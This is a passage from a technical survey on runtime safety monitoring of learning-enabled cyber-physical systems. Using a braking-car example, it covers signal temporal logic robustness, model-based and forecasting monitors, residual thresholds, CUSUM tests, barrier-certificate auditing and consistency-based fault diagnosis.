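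He and colleagues also used SYSAI to map where dirt on the camera lens matters. Dirt was most dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel, but the network tolerated it in many other places. The resulting monitor locates an obstruction, weights it by the risk in that part of the image and raises an alarm only if the risk is high and persists. This should cause fewer false alarms than reacting to every spot, but the paper reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The map was made entirely with the simulator that supplied the network's training images, so it may not carry over to a real runway.

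### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time. It gives every formula a truth value and also a number, the robustness, which measures how clearly the formula is true or false. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, set out the definitions, where f is any function of the measured quantities and φ and ψ are formulas:

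| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| f > 0 | f is positive at t | The value of f at t |
| not φ | φ is false at t | Minus the robustness of φ |
| φ and ψ | Both are true at t | The smaller of the two values |
| always[a, b] φ | φ is true at every time from t + a to t + b | The lowest value for φ in that period |
| eventually[a, b] φ | φ is true at some time in that period | The highest value for φ in that period |
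| φ until[a, b] ψ | ψ is true at some time in that period, and φ is true from t until then | The highest value, over the possible times for ψ, of the smaller of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value up to then |

A formula is true if its robustness is positive and false if its robustness is negative. If the robustness is zero, the formula's truth depends on whether the condition uses ">" or "≥".

For the braking car, the formula is "always gap minus required gap ≥ 0". Suppose it applies for 0.4 s and the monitor gets a reading every 0.1 s. The car travels at a steady 15 m/s, so the required gap stays at 26.25 m. Just before the last reading, the obstacle moves out of the lane, and the next obstacle is 60 m away.

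| Time | Gap | Gap minus required gap | Lowest value so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 30.0 m | 3.75 m | 3.75 m | Unknown |
| 0.1 s | 28.5 m | 2.25 m | 2.25 m | Unknown |
| 0.2 s | 27.0 m | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | Unknown |
| 0.3 s | 25.5 m | −0.75 m | −0.75 m | Violated |
| 0.4 s | 60.0 m | 33.75 m | −0.75 m | Violated |

The robustness over the whole period is −0.75 m because "always" takes the lowest value, so the large margin at the end doesn't offset the violation. If the period had ended at 0.2 s, the formula would have been true with a robustness of 0.75 m.

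The example also shows how easily a constraint can be too strong. If the car had detected the obstacle at 0.2 s, with a gap of 27 m, it would have covered 7.5 m before braking and 18.75 m while braking, and stopped 0.75 m short of the obstacle. The monitor would still have reported a violation at 0.3 s, because the required gap includes the full reaction delay of 0.5 s when only 0.4 s of it remains. If the formula used the remaining delay instead, the required gap at 0.3 s would be 24.75 m and the margin would stay at 0.75 m.

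Robustness is hard to interpret when a formula combines different units. Lin and colleagues use the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the pole must stay within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it cannot exceed 2.4, and a 9° lean does not affect it because the pole still has a margin of 3. Dividing each margin by its limit would make them comparable.

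### Why a monitor answers "unknown"

The first three verdicts in the table are "unknown" because a later reading could still violate the constraint. An "always" formula without an end time could therefore never be satisfied. One good reading satisfies an "eventually" formula, but without a deadline no series of bad readings can violate it.

A deadline ensures a definite answer, but the answer may not come until the deadline. Before then, the lowest robustness so far is useful because the final robustness of an "always" formula can't be higher.

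### What the model adds

The model supplies the required gap, which no sensor measures, and also rules out impossible futures. A monitor without a model has to allow for any sequence of future readings, including one in which the car stops instantly. In assumption-based runtime verification, the monitor considers only futures the model allows, so it can often reach a verdict earlier. For the simpler constraint that the car must never touch the obstacle, a monitor without a model returns "unknown" until the moment of impact. A model might specify a stationary obstacle, no steering, a reaction delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of at most 6 m/s². With this model, if the gap is 25.5 m at 15 m/s and the car hasn't begun to react, every possible future contains a collision. The monitor can report a violation at once, which is 2.5 s before impact if the car brakes as soon as it can and 1.7 s before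 if it doesn't brake.

The stopping-distance constraint combines the no-collision constraint with a model. The model can also allow a positive verdict. Once the car has stopped short of an obstacle that cannot move, the monitor can report that the constraint will hold as long as the car stays there.

These verdicts depend on the model's assumptions. If the obstacle is another car and it drives away, a predicted collision may not happen. Sometimes no run of the model fits the measurements, for instance when the measured gap grows although in the model the obstacle is stationary and the car is approaching it. The monitor should then report that the model doesn't apply instead of giving a verdict.

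Third, the monitor can use the model to work out how uncertainty about a parameter affects the verdict. If the deceleration could be anywhere from 4.5 to 6.5 m/s², the required gap at 15 m/s is between 24.8 and 32.5 m.

| Gap | Margin with weakest brakes | Margin with strongest brakes | Verdict at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 1.5 m | 9.2 m | Satisfied |
| 30 m | −2.5 m | 5.2 m | Unknown |
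| 27 m | −5.5 m | 2.2 m | Unknown |
| 24 m | −8.5 m | −0.8 m | Violated |

A gap of 30 m is inconclusive, because the car can stop in time with strong brakes but not with weak ones. For an "always" formula, the monitor takes the lowest value in each of the two margin columns, and these two values are the ends of an interval for the robustness. If the gap reading can be off by up to 2 m, as assumed earlier, the monitor can report "satisfied" only if the reading is at least 34.5 m.

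Waiting resolves an "unknown" about the future, but it doesn't show how strong the brakes are. If the car in the example keeps its speed, it passes through the inconclusive range in about half a second, after which the constraint is certainly violated.

### Resolving an inconclusive verdict

Designers can treat "unknown" as a violation. The car then never relies on braking power it might not have, but the monitor raises many false alarms. With a gap of 30 m, the car needs a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². If all values between 4.5 and 6.5 m/s² are equally likely, the brakes are too weak in a quarter of cases, so three out of four alarms at this gap are false. At 32 m, about 95% are false. Treating "unknown" as satisfied removes these false alarms, but at 30 m the monitor then fails to warn in the quarter of cases where the brakes are too weak.

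A better estimate of the deceleration would reduce both kinds of error. The car could brake lightly to get new measurements, although light braking provides little information about the maximum deceleration. It could also drive more slowly, since at 14.3 m/s a gap of 30 m is enough even with the weakest brakes. The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and slowing down slightly does much less harm than an emergency stop.

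### Lost, delayed and corrupted measurements

If a lidar reading goes missing, the simplest solution is to reuse the previous one. In the example, this overstates the gap by another 1.5 m every 0.1 s. The monitor can instead use the model to subtract the distance the car has travelled and widen the interval to allow for the obstacle's movement. An obstacle that might be approaching at up to 2 m/s adds 0.2 m of uncertainty every 0.1 s.

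Delays have a similar effect. A reading that is 0.2 s old is 3 m out of date, which is most of the car's 3.75 m margin. If the reading has a time stamp, the monitor can correct for its age. If the delay is known only to be at most 0.2 s, the true gap could be anywhere in a 3 m range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its observations are missing or too uncertain, so that the monitor doesn't treat a doubtful value as reliable.

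A corrupted reading can be wrong by any amount, so a wider interval doesn't help. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, asks when a monitor can still correctly decide whether to switch from a learned controller to a verified fallback. The attacker can write arbitrary values to up to q measurement channels and can also influence the learned controller. The monitor switches only once the system has left a set of permitted states. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the measurements still determine the system's state after any 2q channels are removed.

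The factor of two is easiest to see when all the sensors measure the same gap. If there are two sensors and one is corrupt, their readings disagree and the monitor can't tell which is right. A third sensor gives the monitor two readings that agree, so it can reject the corrupt one. Tolerating one corrupt sensor therefore takes three sensors, enough that one remains after any two are removed.

Al-Eryani's second theorem weakens the condition. The remaining measurements need to determine only the quantities in the safety constraint, not the whole state. In a simulation of a mobile-phone network with six cells, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt channel out of eight when the constraint covered the load in every cell, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered only the total load. Narrowing the constraint to three of the six cells did not raise the number above one.

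When the condition fails, the monitor can consider every state that is consistent with the measurements and switch if any of them is outside the permitted set. Suppose a car has only a camera and a lidar, which measure the gap ahead as 40 m and 30 m. If the required gap is 26.25 m, both readings satisfy the constraint and the car can carry on, but if it is 35 m, the lidar reading violates the constraint and the car has to switch. This method is safe as long as one of the readings is right, but an attacker who makes the camera report 10 m can stop the car at will.

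Al-Eryani tested this kind of monitor in the simulated network, where a load deviation of 1 counts as an overload. Its estimate of the state was always a few steps old, but the monitor corrected for this delay, switched at step 13 and kept the peak deviation at 0.58. Without the correction, it switched only at step 18, two steps after the overload began, and the peak reached 18.5.

The proofs assume a linear model with correct parameters, no reaction delay and noise-free measurements. With noise, the condition is still necessary, but the monitor can be wrong whenever it rejects the true state as inconsistent. The result is also relevant without an attacker, because a learned detector that is wrong by an arbitrary amount counts as a corrupt channel. The number of sensors needed then depends on how many channels can fail together. If fog can corrupt the camera and lidar measurements at the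 same time, the car needs five sensors that measure the gap instead of three.

### Forecasting the safety margin

Some monitors predict the margin so they can raise an alarm before a violation. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) trained neural networks to forecast the margin for the next 3 s, which they treat as the minimum time a person needs to take over. The inputs are recent values of the margin, recent outputs of the learned component, and conditions such as the weather.

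The forecast is a probability distribution, and designers choose which percentile the monitor checks. A monitor that checks the median raises an alarm when a violation is more likely than not, while one that checks the 99.5th percentile raises an alarm when the probability of a violation is at least about 0.5%. Sharifi and colleagues tested both settings on a simulated taxiing aircraft and a simulated car. The table shows the results for the network that was best overall. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted.

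| Constraint | Precision / recall with median | Precision / recall with 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: distance from centreline | 99% / 98.5% | 92% / almost 100% |
| Aircraft: heading | 80% / 62% | 31% / 93% |
| Car: distance from centreline | 88% / 63% | 61% / 98.5% |

For the aircraft's distance, the cautious setting reduced the average number of missed violations from 729 to 17 but increased false alarms from 348 to 4,026. Violations of the heading limit were rarer in the data, and with the cautious setting about seven in ten alarms were false.

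The network needed about 2 ms per forecast on a powerful data-centre graphics card. Sharifi and colleagues compare this with control cycles of 10 ms or more in racing cars and drones, so the monitor would be fast enough if an on-board computer could match that speed. This network was less accurate when forecasting 12 s ahead than 3 s ahead.

The accuracy figures may be too high for new situations, because the test data came from later parts of the same runs as the training data. The monitor also needs a correct current value of the margin. Unlike the stopping-distance formula, the network has no parameter for braking strength.

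### Predicting violations in unfamiliar conditions

A forecasting network can be wrong when conditions differ from its training data. Lin and colleagues correct for this with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts a safety allowance according to recent errors. Their monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions from its last five, calculates the robustness of the constraint and subtracts the allowance. It raises an alarm if the result is negative.

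To set C, the monitor compares earlier forecasts with what happened and chooses a value that covers a share 1 − δₜ of the past errors. After each step it updates δₜ:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast was too optimistic by more than C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to increase C, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore offset one failure, so in the long run C is too small 10% of the time, even if conditions change.

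The guarantee holds only on average over time. Their formula allows a failure rate of up to 0.1 + 21/T over T steps, which is about 20% over 200 steps, the maximum run length in one of their experiments. Failures can also cluster at the most dangerous moments.

A larger allowance causes more false alarms, so Lin and colleagues also save situations where the forecast was badly wrong and train additional predictors on them. During operation, the monitor chooses the predictor whose training data best match the current situation. The table shows recall and precision in simulations of three unfamiliar conditions.

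| Condition | Forecast alone | With adaptive allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | 48% / 100% | 56% / 92% | 94% / 76% |
| Small car, noisy lidar | 79% / 97% | 96% / 61% | 98% / 79% |
| Race car, five other vehicles instead of one | 82% / 71% | 97% / 54% | 98% / 59% |

With both additions, the alarm came on average almost five steps before the violation, the longest warning possible with a five-step forecast.

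With the missing lidar rays, most of the improvement came from retraining, which requires data from the new condition and took thousands of passes through the data for the small car. The middle column is the relevant one when a car first encounters such a condition, and there the monitor missed 44% of the violations. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the positions of the vehicle and the obstacles without error. Their small car drives badly because its controller gets faulty lidar data, but the monitor doesn't depend on those data, as a real car's monitor often would.

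### Monitors drafted by language models

Writing constraints and contracts by hand is slow, and language models might help. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes using them to extract requirements from documents, draft contracts and point out missing assumptions. Engineers or formal tools would then check that each draft has correct syntax and consistent types, contains no contradictions, is linked to the system's requirements and agrees with observed behaviour. The paper is a research agenda and does not test such monitors, so it does not measure how often the drafts would be right or how many errors these checks would catch.

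Some errors could be hard to catch. For example, a language model might translate "keep enough distance to stop" into "gap ≥ v²/(2a)", leaving out the reaction delay. The formula is well formed, has metres on both sides and contains no contradiction, but at 15 m/s it requires a gap of 18.75 m instead of 26.25 m. Recorded drives would expose the mistake only if they included a gap between those two values that someone had marked as unsafe.

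## Detecting a departure from the model

A system can satisfy every constraint and still have a fault, such as the camera error in the braking example. Similarly, a car whose brakes have lost half their strength still keeps a safe gap while the road ahead is empty. In either case, a monitor that checks only constraints may raise no alarm until the safety margin is gone.

*Detection of Unknown Errors in Human-Centered Systems* (Maity, Banerjee and Gupta, 2024) gives a toy example in which an error enters at time 20 but the output doesn't cross its safety threshold until time 30.1. To detect the error before then, a monitor needs a prediction of how the healthy system would behave.

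### Three ways to produce a residual

Noise alone makes most residuals (measurement minus prediction) differ from zero, so monitors usually divide them by the standard deviation they would have in a healthy system.

An observer, such as a Kalman filter, runs the model alongside the system and predicts the next measurement. For the braking car described earlier, it predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s², and the combined standard deviation of prediction error and sensor noise is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 m/s². A measured deceleration of 3.0 m/s² gives a residual of −3.0 m/s², which is 4.2 standard deviations below the prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, healthy brakes would produce a reading this low about once in 90,000 measurements.

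A consistency relation compares sensors with one another. The camera and the lidar measure the same gap, so their readings should nearly agree, but they differ by 10 m. If each can be off by up to 2 m, as assumed earlier, the readings of healthy sensors differ by at most 4 m.

The monitor can also re-estimate a parameter and compare it with its certified value, which the safety argument relies on. In the earlier example, two readings of 3.0 lowered the estimate to 4.0 m/s², 2.0 below the certified 6. This residual is less noisy than a single reading, but it lags behind the fault.

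| Residual | Possible causes | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deceleration 3.0 m/s² below the prediction | Worn brakes, a wet road, a faulty deceleration sensor | Any error in the gap readings |
| Camera reading 10 m above lidar reading | An error in either sensor, or two sensors that track different objects | An equal error in both sensors, weak brakes |
| Estimated braking strength 2.0 m/s² below the certified value | The same as for the deceleration | Any error in the gap readings, a brake fault since the car last braked |

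None of the three identifies a single cause, but each narrows the search, because weak brakes cannot make the camera and the lidar disagree.

### Choosing a threshold

The monitor raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold. The table shows the error rates for one reading of the deceleration, again with normally distributed errors.

| Threshold | Alarm below | False alarms with healthy brakes | Missed if strength falls to 4.5 m/s² | Missed if strength falls to 3 m/s² |
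|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 4.6 m/s² | 2.3% | 43% | 0.08% |
| 3 standard deviations | 3.9 m/s² | 0.13% | 89% | 4% |
| 4 standard deviations | 3.2 m/s² | 0.003% | 99.6% | 37% |

A monitor may test a residual such as the camera–lidar difference ten times per second, or 36,000 times per hour. At a false-alarm rate of 0.13% per test, it would produce about 49 false alarms per hour. Consecutive errors are usually similar, so the alarms would tend to come in clusters. Engineers could keep the probability of any false alarm in an hour below 5% by dividing the 5% among the tests, but that would raise the threshold to about 4.7 standard deviations.

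Small, persistent faults are easier to detect by accumulating evidence over many readings. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, subtracts an allowance from each residual and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. Assuming independent errors, the next table compares a single-reading test with a CUSUM that has an allowance of 1 standard deviation and a limit of 4.

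| Average number of readings | Single reading above 3 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Until a false alarm | 740 | About 15,000 |
| To detect a shift of 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| To detect a shift of 4.2 standard deviations | 1.1 | 1.8 |

CUSUM is better for the small fault but slightly slower for the large one, so a monitor might use both tests. At ten readings per second, this CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 25 minutes.

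### Auditing a barrier certificate

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however often the monitor checks the data. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies such tests to barrier certificates, a kind of safety proof.

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the system, and a number of at least 1 to every unsafe state. If B never rises on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. A system that starts at B = 0.05 therefore stays safe with a probability of at least 95%. When engineers train a neural network to represent B, however, B may rise on average in states that the training data missed, or after the environment changes.

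The monitor tests the condition by placing imaginary bets that B will rise. It starts with a stake of M = 1 and updates it after every step:

new M = old M · (1 + λ · change in B)

With λ = 4, a rise in B from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies the stake by 1.2, and a fall from 0.20 to 0.15 multiplies it by 0.8. If the certificate is valid, the stake cannot grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the stake M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake has grown twentyfold.

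The monitor sets λ from recent changes in B, giving older changes less weight. It doesn't bet when B has been falling recently, and it caps λ at 1/B so the stake can't become negative. It must set λ before it observes the next change, or the guarantee would fail.

The guarantee covers one episode, such as a single trip. To limit the probability of a false alarm over 100 trips to 5%, engineers could allow 0.05% per trip, but the stake would then have to grow 2,000-fold before the monitor raised an alarm. Engineers can get earlier alarms by lowering the threshold early in an episode, but in one of Cao and colleagues' settings this raises the limit on the probability of a false alarm from 5% to 13.6%.

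Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. They compared their adaptive bets with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. The table shows the results with a constant threshold and α = 5%.

| Test | Adaptive bets | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate: highest false-alarm rate from any starting state | 0.9% | 4.8% |
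| Disturbance from step 100 invalidates the certificate: starting states with alarms in over 5% of runs | 82% | 18% |
| Certificate invalid from the start: starting states with alarms in over 5% of runs | 79% | 24% |

On a second system with a valid certificate, neither method raised an alarm. In the disturbed system, no run became unsafe, but the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs when its threshold was set to make it slower to raise one. These alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but an operator might well regard them as false.

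Another experiment used a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The faults included rotated movement commands and a constant force on the hand, and a run counted as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. Of 180 runs with faults, 83 became unsafe without the monitor and 19 when an alarm stopped the arm. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs. Cao and colleagues used the early-alarm setting with α = 10%, for which their formula guarantees only a false-alarm probability of at most about 27%. With a constant threshold, 40 of the runs with faults became unsafe.

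Some of the arms left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. Its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed faults. Stopping the robot also didn't complete the task. The robot completed it in only 12 of the faulty runs without the monitor and 10 with it.

The method needs only the state and the value of B, not a model of the system's dynamics. Evaluation and monitoring took 0.43 ms per step on the robot. But without a model, an engineer has no physical parameter, such as braking strength, to inspect after an alarm. A rotated command and a push on the hand both raise B, so the engineer would need other evidence to tell them apart.

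### Comparing a device with its certified behaviour

Another approach is to recover a physical model from a device's operating data and compare it with the certified one. *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* (Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta) tries this on an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and adjusts their insulin. The software first finds abrupt changes in the data and groups them into control modes. It then fits equations for each mode, which gives a hybrid automaton to compare with the manufacturer's.

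Lamrani and colleagues compare the ranges of states that the two automata can reach. They consider the device safe if the learned range covers the certified one and contains no unsafe states, and unsafe if the learned range extends into unsafe states by more than the possible learning error. Other cases remain uncertain because the device may have changed or the software may have learned the model badly.

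For one person with type 1 diabetes, the software recovered three control modes, and the two ranges were nearly the same. The glucose readings and meal data came from work with the Mayo Clinic, but the insulin levels came from a simulator. The method also assumes noise-free data. Lamrani and colleagues report no test on a faulty device, so the result is evidence that the method can recognise a match, but not that it can detect a departure.

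Maity and colleagues simulated faults in three devices. They recovered the coefficients of the physical equations from fault-free data, then used more fault-free data to find how much the coefficients normally vary. During operation, their monitor recovers the coefficients again and raises an alarm if the largest relative deviation is outside the normal range. For comparison, they reimplemented an earlier method that checks the outputs.

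| Device | Fault | Found from coefficients | Found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Blocked cartridge | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Aircraft pitch control | Error in the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Braking car | Programming error that cuts a controller setting from 10,000 to 16 | 11 of 11 | Not reported |

These results suggest that coefficients can reveal faults while the outputs still look normal. But the tests are small, and Maity and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. They call their detection rate "positive predictive value", but that term normally means the share of alarms that are correct, which can't be calculated from faulty runs alone. For the insulin pump, the normal range comes from only six fault-free tests.

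The coefficients are also a poor guide to the cause. In the insulin tests, one coefficient is the volume by which the model divides the glucose from a meal. Its value was 198 in the fault-free training data and between 143 and 318 with a blocked cartridge, although a blockage doesn't change the patient's body. The estimator had no term for the missing insulin, so it adjusted the existing coefficients instead.

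People can cause departures too. Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, study patients who eat without telling the artificial pancreas, so it doesn't give the usual mealtime dose. They note that a fault in the pump or its controller can have the same effect. Their detector turns the relation between glucose and insulin into images and classifies them separately for each patient, using data from five people.

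A monitor also has to recover the coefficients before the error becomes dangerous. *Hardware Software Optimizations for Fast Model Recovery on Reconfigurable Architectures* (2025) tested one recovery method on a small programmable chip and found it fast enough for insulin delivery, which allows more than five minutes, but not for a car or an aircraft. *Fast Online Digital Twinning on FPGA for Mission Critical Applications* (2025) reports, based on a simulation, that a different method could let an F8 Crusader aircraft react in under a second, compared with five seconds for a human pilot.

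### Judging perception by its predictions

Prediction errors might also be a way to check learned perception. *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) divides an autonomous system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which relies on that model. Conventional monitors can usually keep the actions safe if the model is accurate, so the safety argument depends mainly on the model's accuracy.

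One proposal is to use the model to predict the next input. If the prediction is nearly right, the system makes a small correction to the model, and if it is badly wrong, the system treats the error as a warning. Slides on *Model-Centered Assurance* list four possible causes of a large error: inputs unlike the training data, an attack, an inaccurate model, and an unexpected change in the world. A single check can therefore detect several kinds of failure, but the size of the error doesn't show which one occurred.

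The prediction also needs a suitable level of detail. Jha and colleagues favour predicting a list of detected objects rather than individual pixels, because details such as colour are often irrelevant. For the braking car, the list might contain a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead. At 15 m/s, the model predicts a distance of 38.5 m after 0.1 s. If the camera always adds 10 m to the true distance, its next reading is also 38.5 m and there is no prediction error. If it instead overstates every distance by a third, its next reading is 38.0 m, and the difference from the original prediction grows to 5 m within a second. Jha and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that a small error means all is well only if there are no systematic faults.

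The 2020 paper is conceptual and includes no case study. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby still described this kind of prediction as a possible way to build trustworthy models. Such prediction is a plausible complement to comparing sensors, but these works don't establish how many perception faults it would catch.

### When the model is wrong

A residual shows that the system's behaviour differs from the model's, but the error may be in the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes a similar point about testing, where violations can reveal assumptions or simplifications that don't match physical behaviour.

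Because the stopping-distance model has no slope term, healthy brakes on a 10% descent produce a residual of about 1.4 standard deviations. A single-reading test with a threshold of 3 will usually miss it, but the CUSUM in the earlier example grows by 0.4 per reading on average and reaches its limit after about ten readings. Accumulating evidence makes it possible to detect small faults, but it also makes small errors in the model trigger alarms, and more data from the same slope make the false alarm more certain.

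Engineers can design a robust residual, which cancels an effect that the model leaves out. The car could measure its deceleration just before braking and subtract it from the deceleration during braking. Ignoring air and rolling resistance, the result for healthy brakes is 7 − 1 = 6 m/s² uphill and 5 − (−1) = 6 m/s² downhill. But the subtraction combines the noise of two readings, and it hides a brake that drags all the time, because the drag also slows the car before braking. Engineers also can't cancel an effect they don't know about.

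When a monitor raises a false alarm, it helps to know which consistency relation caused it. *PIA* (2026) uses a language model at design time to write these relations for an industrial plant, and links each one to named equipment. Operators can trace a false alarm to its relation and replace that relation without retraining the rest. A version without the equipment names detected anomalies almost as well, so the names mainly helped locate the problem.

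Adaptive thresholds allow larger residuals when the model is less reliable. In hilly country, the car's monitor could lower its alarm limit by 1 m/s² to allow for a 10% descent. With the threshold of 3 standard deviations, the limit falls from 3.9 to 2.9 m/s², so a reading of 3.0 no longer raises an alarm, even if the car is on a flat stretch and has lost half its braking strength. A threshold that adjusts to recent errors has a further weakness, because a slowly growing fault can raise it.

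Set-based methods predict a range of behaviour instead of a single value. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow and Urbano, 2026) uses data to make this range large enough to enclose the real system's behaviour, with a statistical guarantee. Engineers can model components separately, and the combined model inherits a guarantee from the component models. The method is for checking designs after each revision, but a monitor could use the same ranges and raise an alarm when a measurement falls outside them.

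For the braking car, a range that allows for hills and noise might run from 4 to 8 m/s². A reading of 3.0 would be outside it, but brakes that had lost a quarter of their strength would give readings of around 4.5, so the monitor would usually miss the fault. The guarantee also depends on the calibration data. If engineers collected them only on flat roads, the range would be narrower, and healthy brakes on a steep descent could trigger a false alarm.

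## Finding which faults explain a violated constraint

A residual shows that something is wrong with the braking car, but the right response depends on which part is at fault. If the camera detector is wrong, the car can rely on its lidar and radar instead. If the brakes are weak, better distance readings don't help, and the car has to drive more slowly or keep a longer gap.

### Diagnosis by consistency

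In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis problem consists of a system description SD, a list of components, and observations OBS. SD contains the rules that apply to each component c while it is healthy, which means while its fault variable AB(c) is false. If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is healthy, at least one component must be faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components for which

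SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) for every c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) for every other c}

is consistent. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would also make this consistent. Without this condition, a diagnosis could simply list every component.

With the 2 m error limit used earlier, any two healthy distance sensors on the car differ by at most 4 m. The camera reads 40 m, the lidar 30 m and the radar 30.5 m, so the camera and lidar can't both be healthy, and neither can the camera and radar. Reiter uses the term "conflict set" for a set of components that can't all be healthy. The minimal conflict sets here are {camera, lidar} and {camera, radar}.

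Every diagnosis has to include at least one component from each conflict set. Otherwise all the components in some conflict set would count as healthy, and the contradiction would remain. A set that overlaps with every conflict set is a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets. The car has two:

- {camera}
- {lidar, radar}

The set {camera, lidar} also overlaps with both conflict sets, but it isn't minimal because the camera alone is enough.

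Software could test all eight subsets of three components for consistency, but 30 components have more than a billion subsets, so Reiter's algorithm builds the diagnoses from conflict sets instead. Smith and Wilkerson later co-wrote a correction because the published algorithm could miss some diagnoses.

Both of the car's diagnoses fit the readings. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) points out that consistency-based diagnosis rejects candidates when there is enough evidence against them, so more than one may remain. Engineers often rank the remaining candidates by probability. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, a camera fault alone is 99 times as likely as a fault in both the lidar and the radar. The two wrong readings would also have to agree by chance. More measurements also help. If a fourth sensor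 read 30 m too, the alternative to {camera} would need three simultaneous faults.

The brakes are a fourth component. Their rule, which ignores measurement noise, is that healthy brakes decelerate the car at 6 m/s². A measured deceleration of 3 m/s² contradicts this rule, so {brakes} is a conflict set and every diagnosis must include the brakes. The car's diagnoses become {camera, brakes} and {lidar, radar, brakes}.

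A fault variable can also belong to a parameter. *BRIDGE* (Travé-Massuyès and Escobet, 2019) shows how to add parameters to the list of components. In the stopping-distance model, a and τ could each have a fault variable. The earlier 45 m stop, which weak brakes or a long delay could explain, would then have the diagnoses {a} and {τ}.

### Fault signature tables

Control engineers usually prepare a table that shows which residuals each fault should affect. During operation, the monitor compares the current pattern of residuals with each column of the table. In this table for the car, 1 means that a residual is over its threshold.

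| Residual | Camera fault | Lidar fault | Radar fault | Brake fault | Camera and brake faults | Current pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera and radar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lidar and radar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceleration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The current pattern matches only the column for camera and brake faults, so the table gives one answer where the logical method gave two. The table excludes a simultaneous lidar and radar fault because the lidar and the radar agree.

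Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, identify two assumptions behind this. The first, exoneration, is that a faulty component always disturbs every residual that depends on it. The second is that simultaneous faults never cancel each other out. Both assumptions can fail in the car. A lidar error of 3 m would probably stay below the 4 m threshold. If the lidar and the radar both detected a metal sign 30 m away while the camera correctly measured 40 m to the obstacle, the pattern would be the same as for a camera fault.

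Cordier and colleagues illustrate the difference with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Both outputs should be 12, but one is 10. The signature table gives a fault in either or both of the two components that affect only the wrong output. The logical method also gives two pairs of faults in which one fault affects both outputs and the other happens to correct the second output. Cordier and colleagues prove that the methods give the same diagnoses if they use the same assumptions. To drop the exoneration assumption, an engineer replaces each 1 in the table with an X, which matches both 0 and 1.

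A table contains only the combinations of faults that engineers put in it. Four components can fail in 15 combinations and eleven in 2,047, so engineers mostly consider single faults, according to Travé-Massuyès and Escobet. Diagnosis with a table is fast because nearly all the work happens before operation.

Residuals also differ in how well they separate faults. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) includes a table for a turbocharged petrol engine with eleven possible faults. With the seven original residuals, one fault affects no residual, and three pairs of faults affect identical sets of residuals. Adding five residuals makes that one fault detectable and separates two of the pairs. The last pair remains indistinguishable because both faults affect all twelve residuals.

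### Faults unrelated to the violation

The car's monitor reports that a 30 m gap is too short because the car needs 45 m to stop. The most likely diagnosis is {camera, brakes}. The camera is included because its reading contradicts the lidar's, though it has no bearing on the stopping distance. An ordinary diagnosis has to explain every contradiction in the observations, so it would be the same whichever constraint the monitor was checking.

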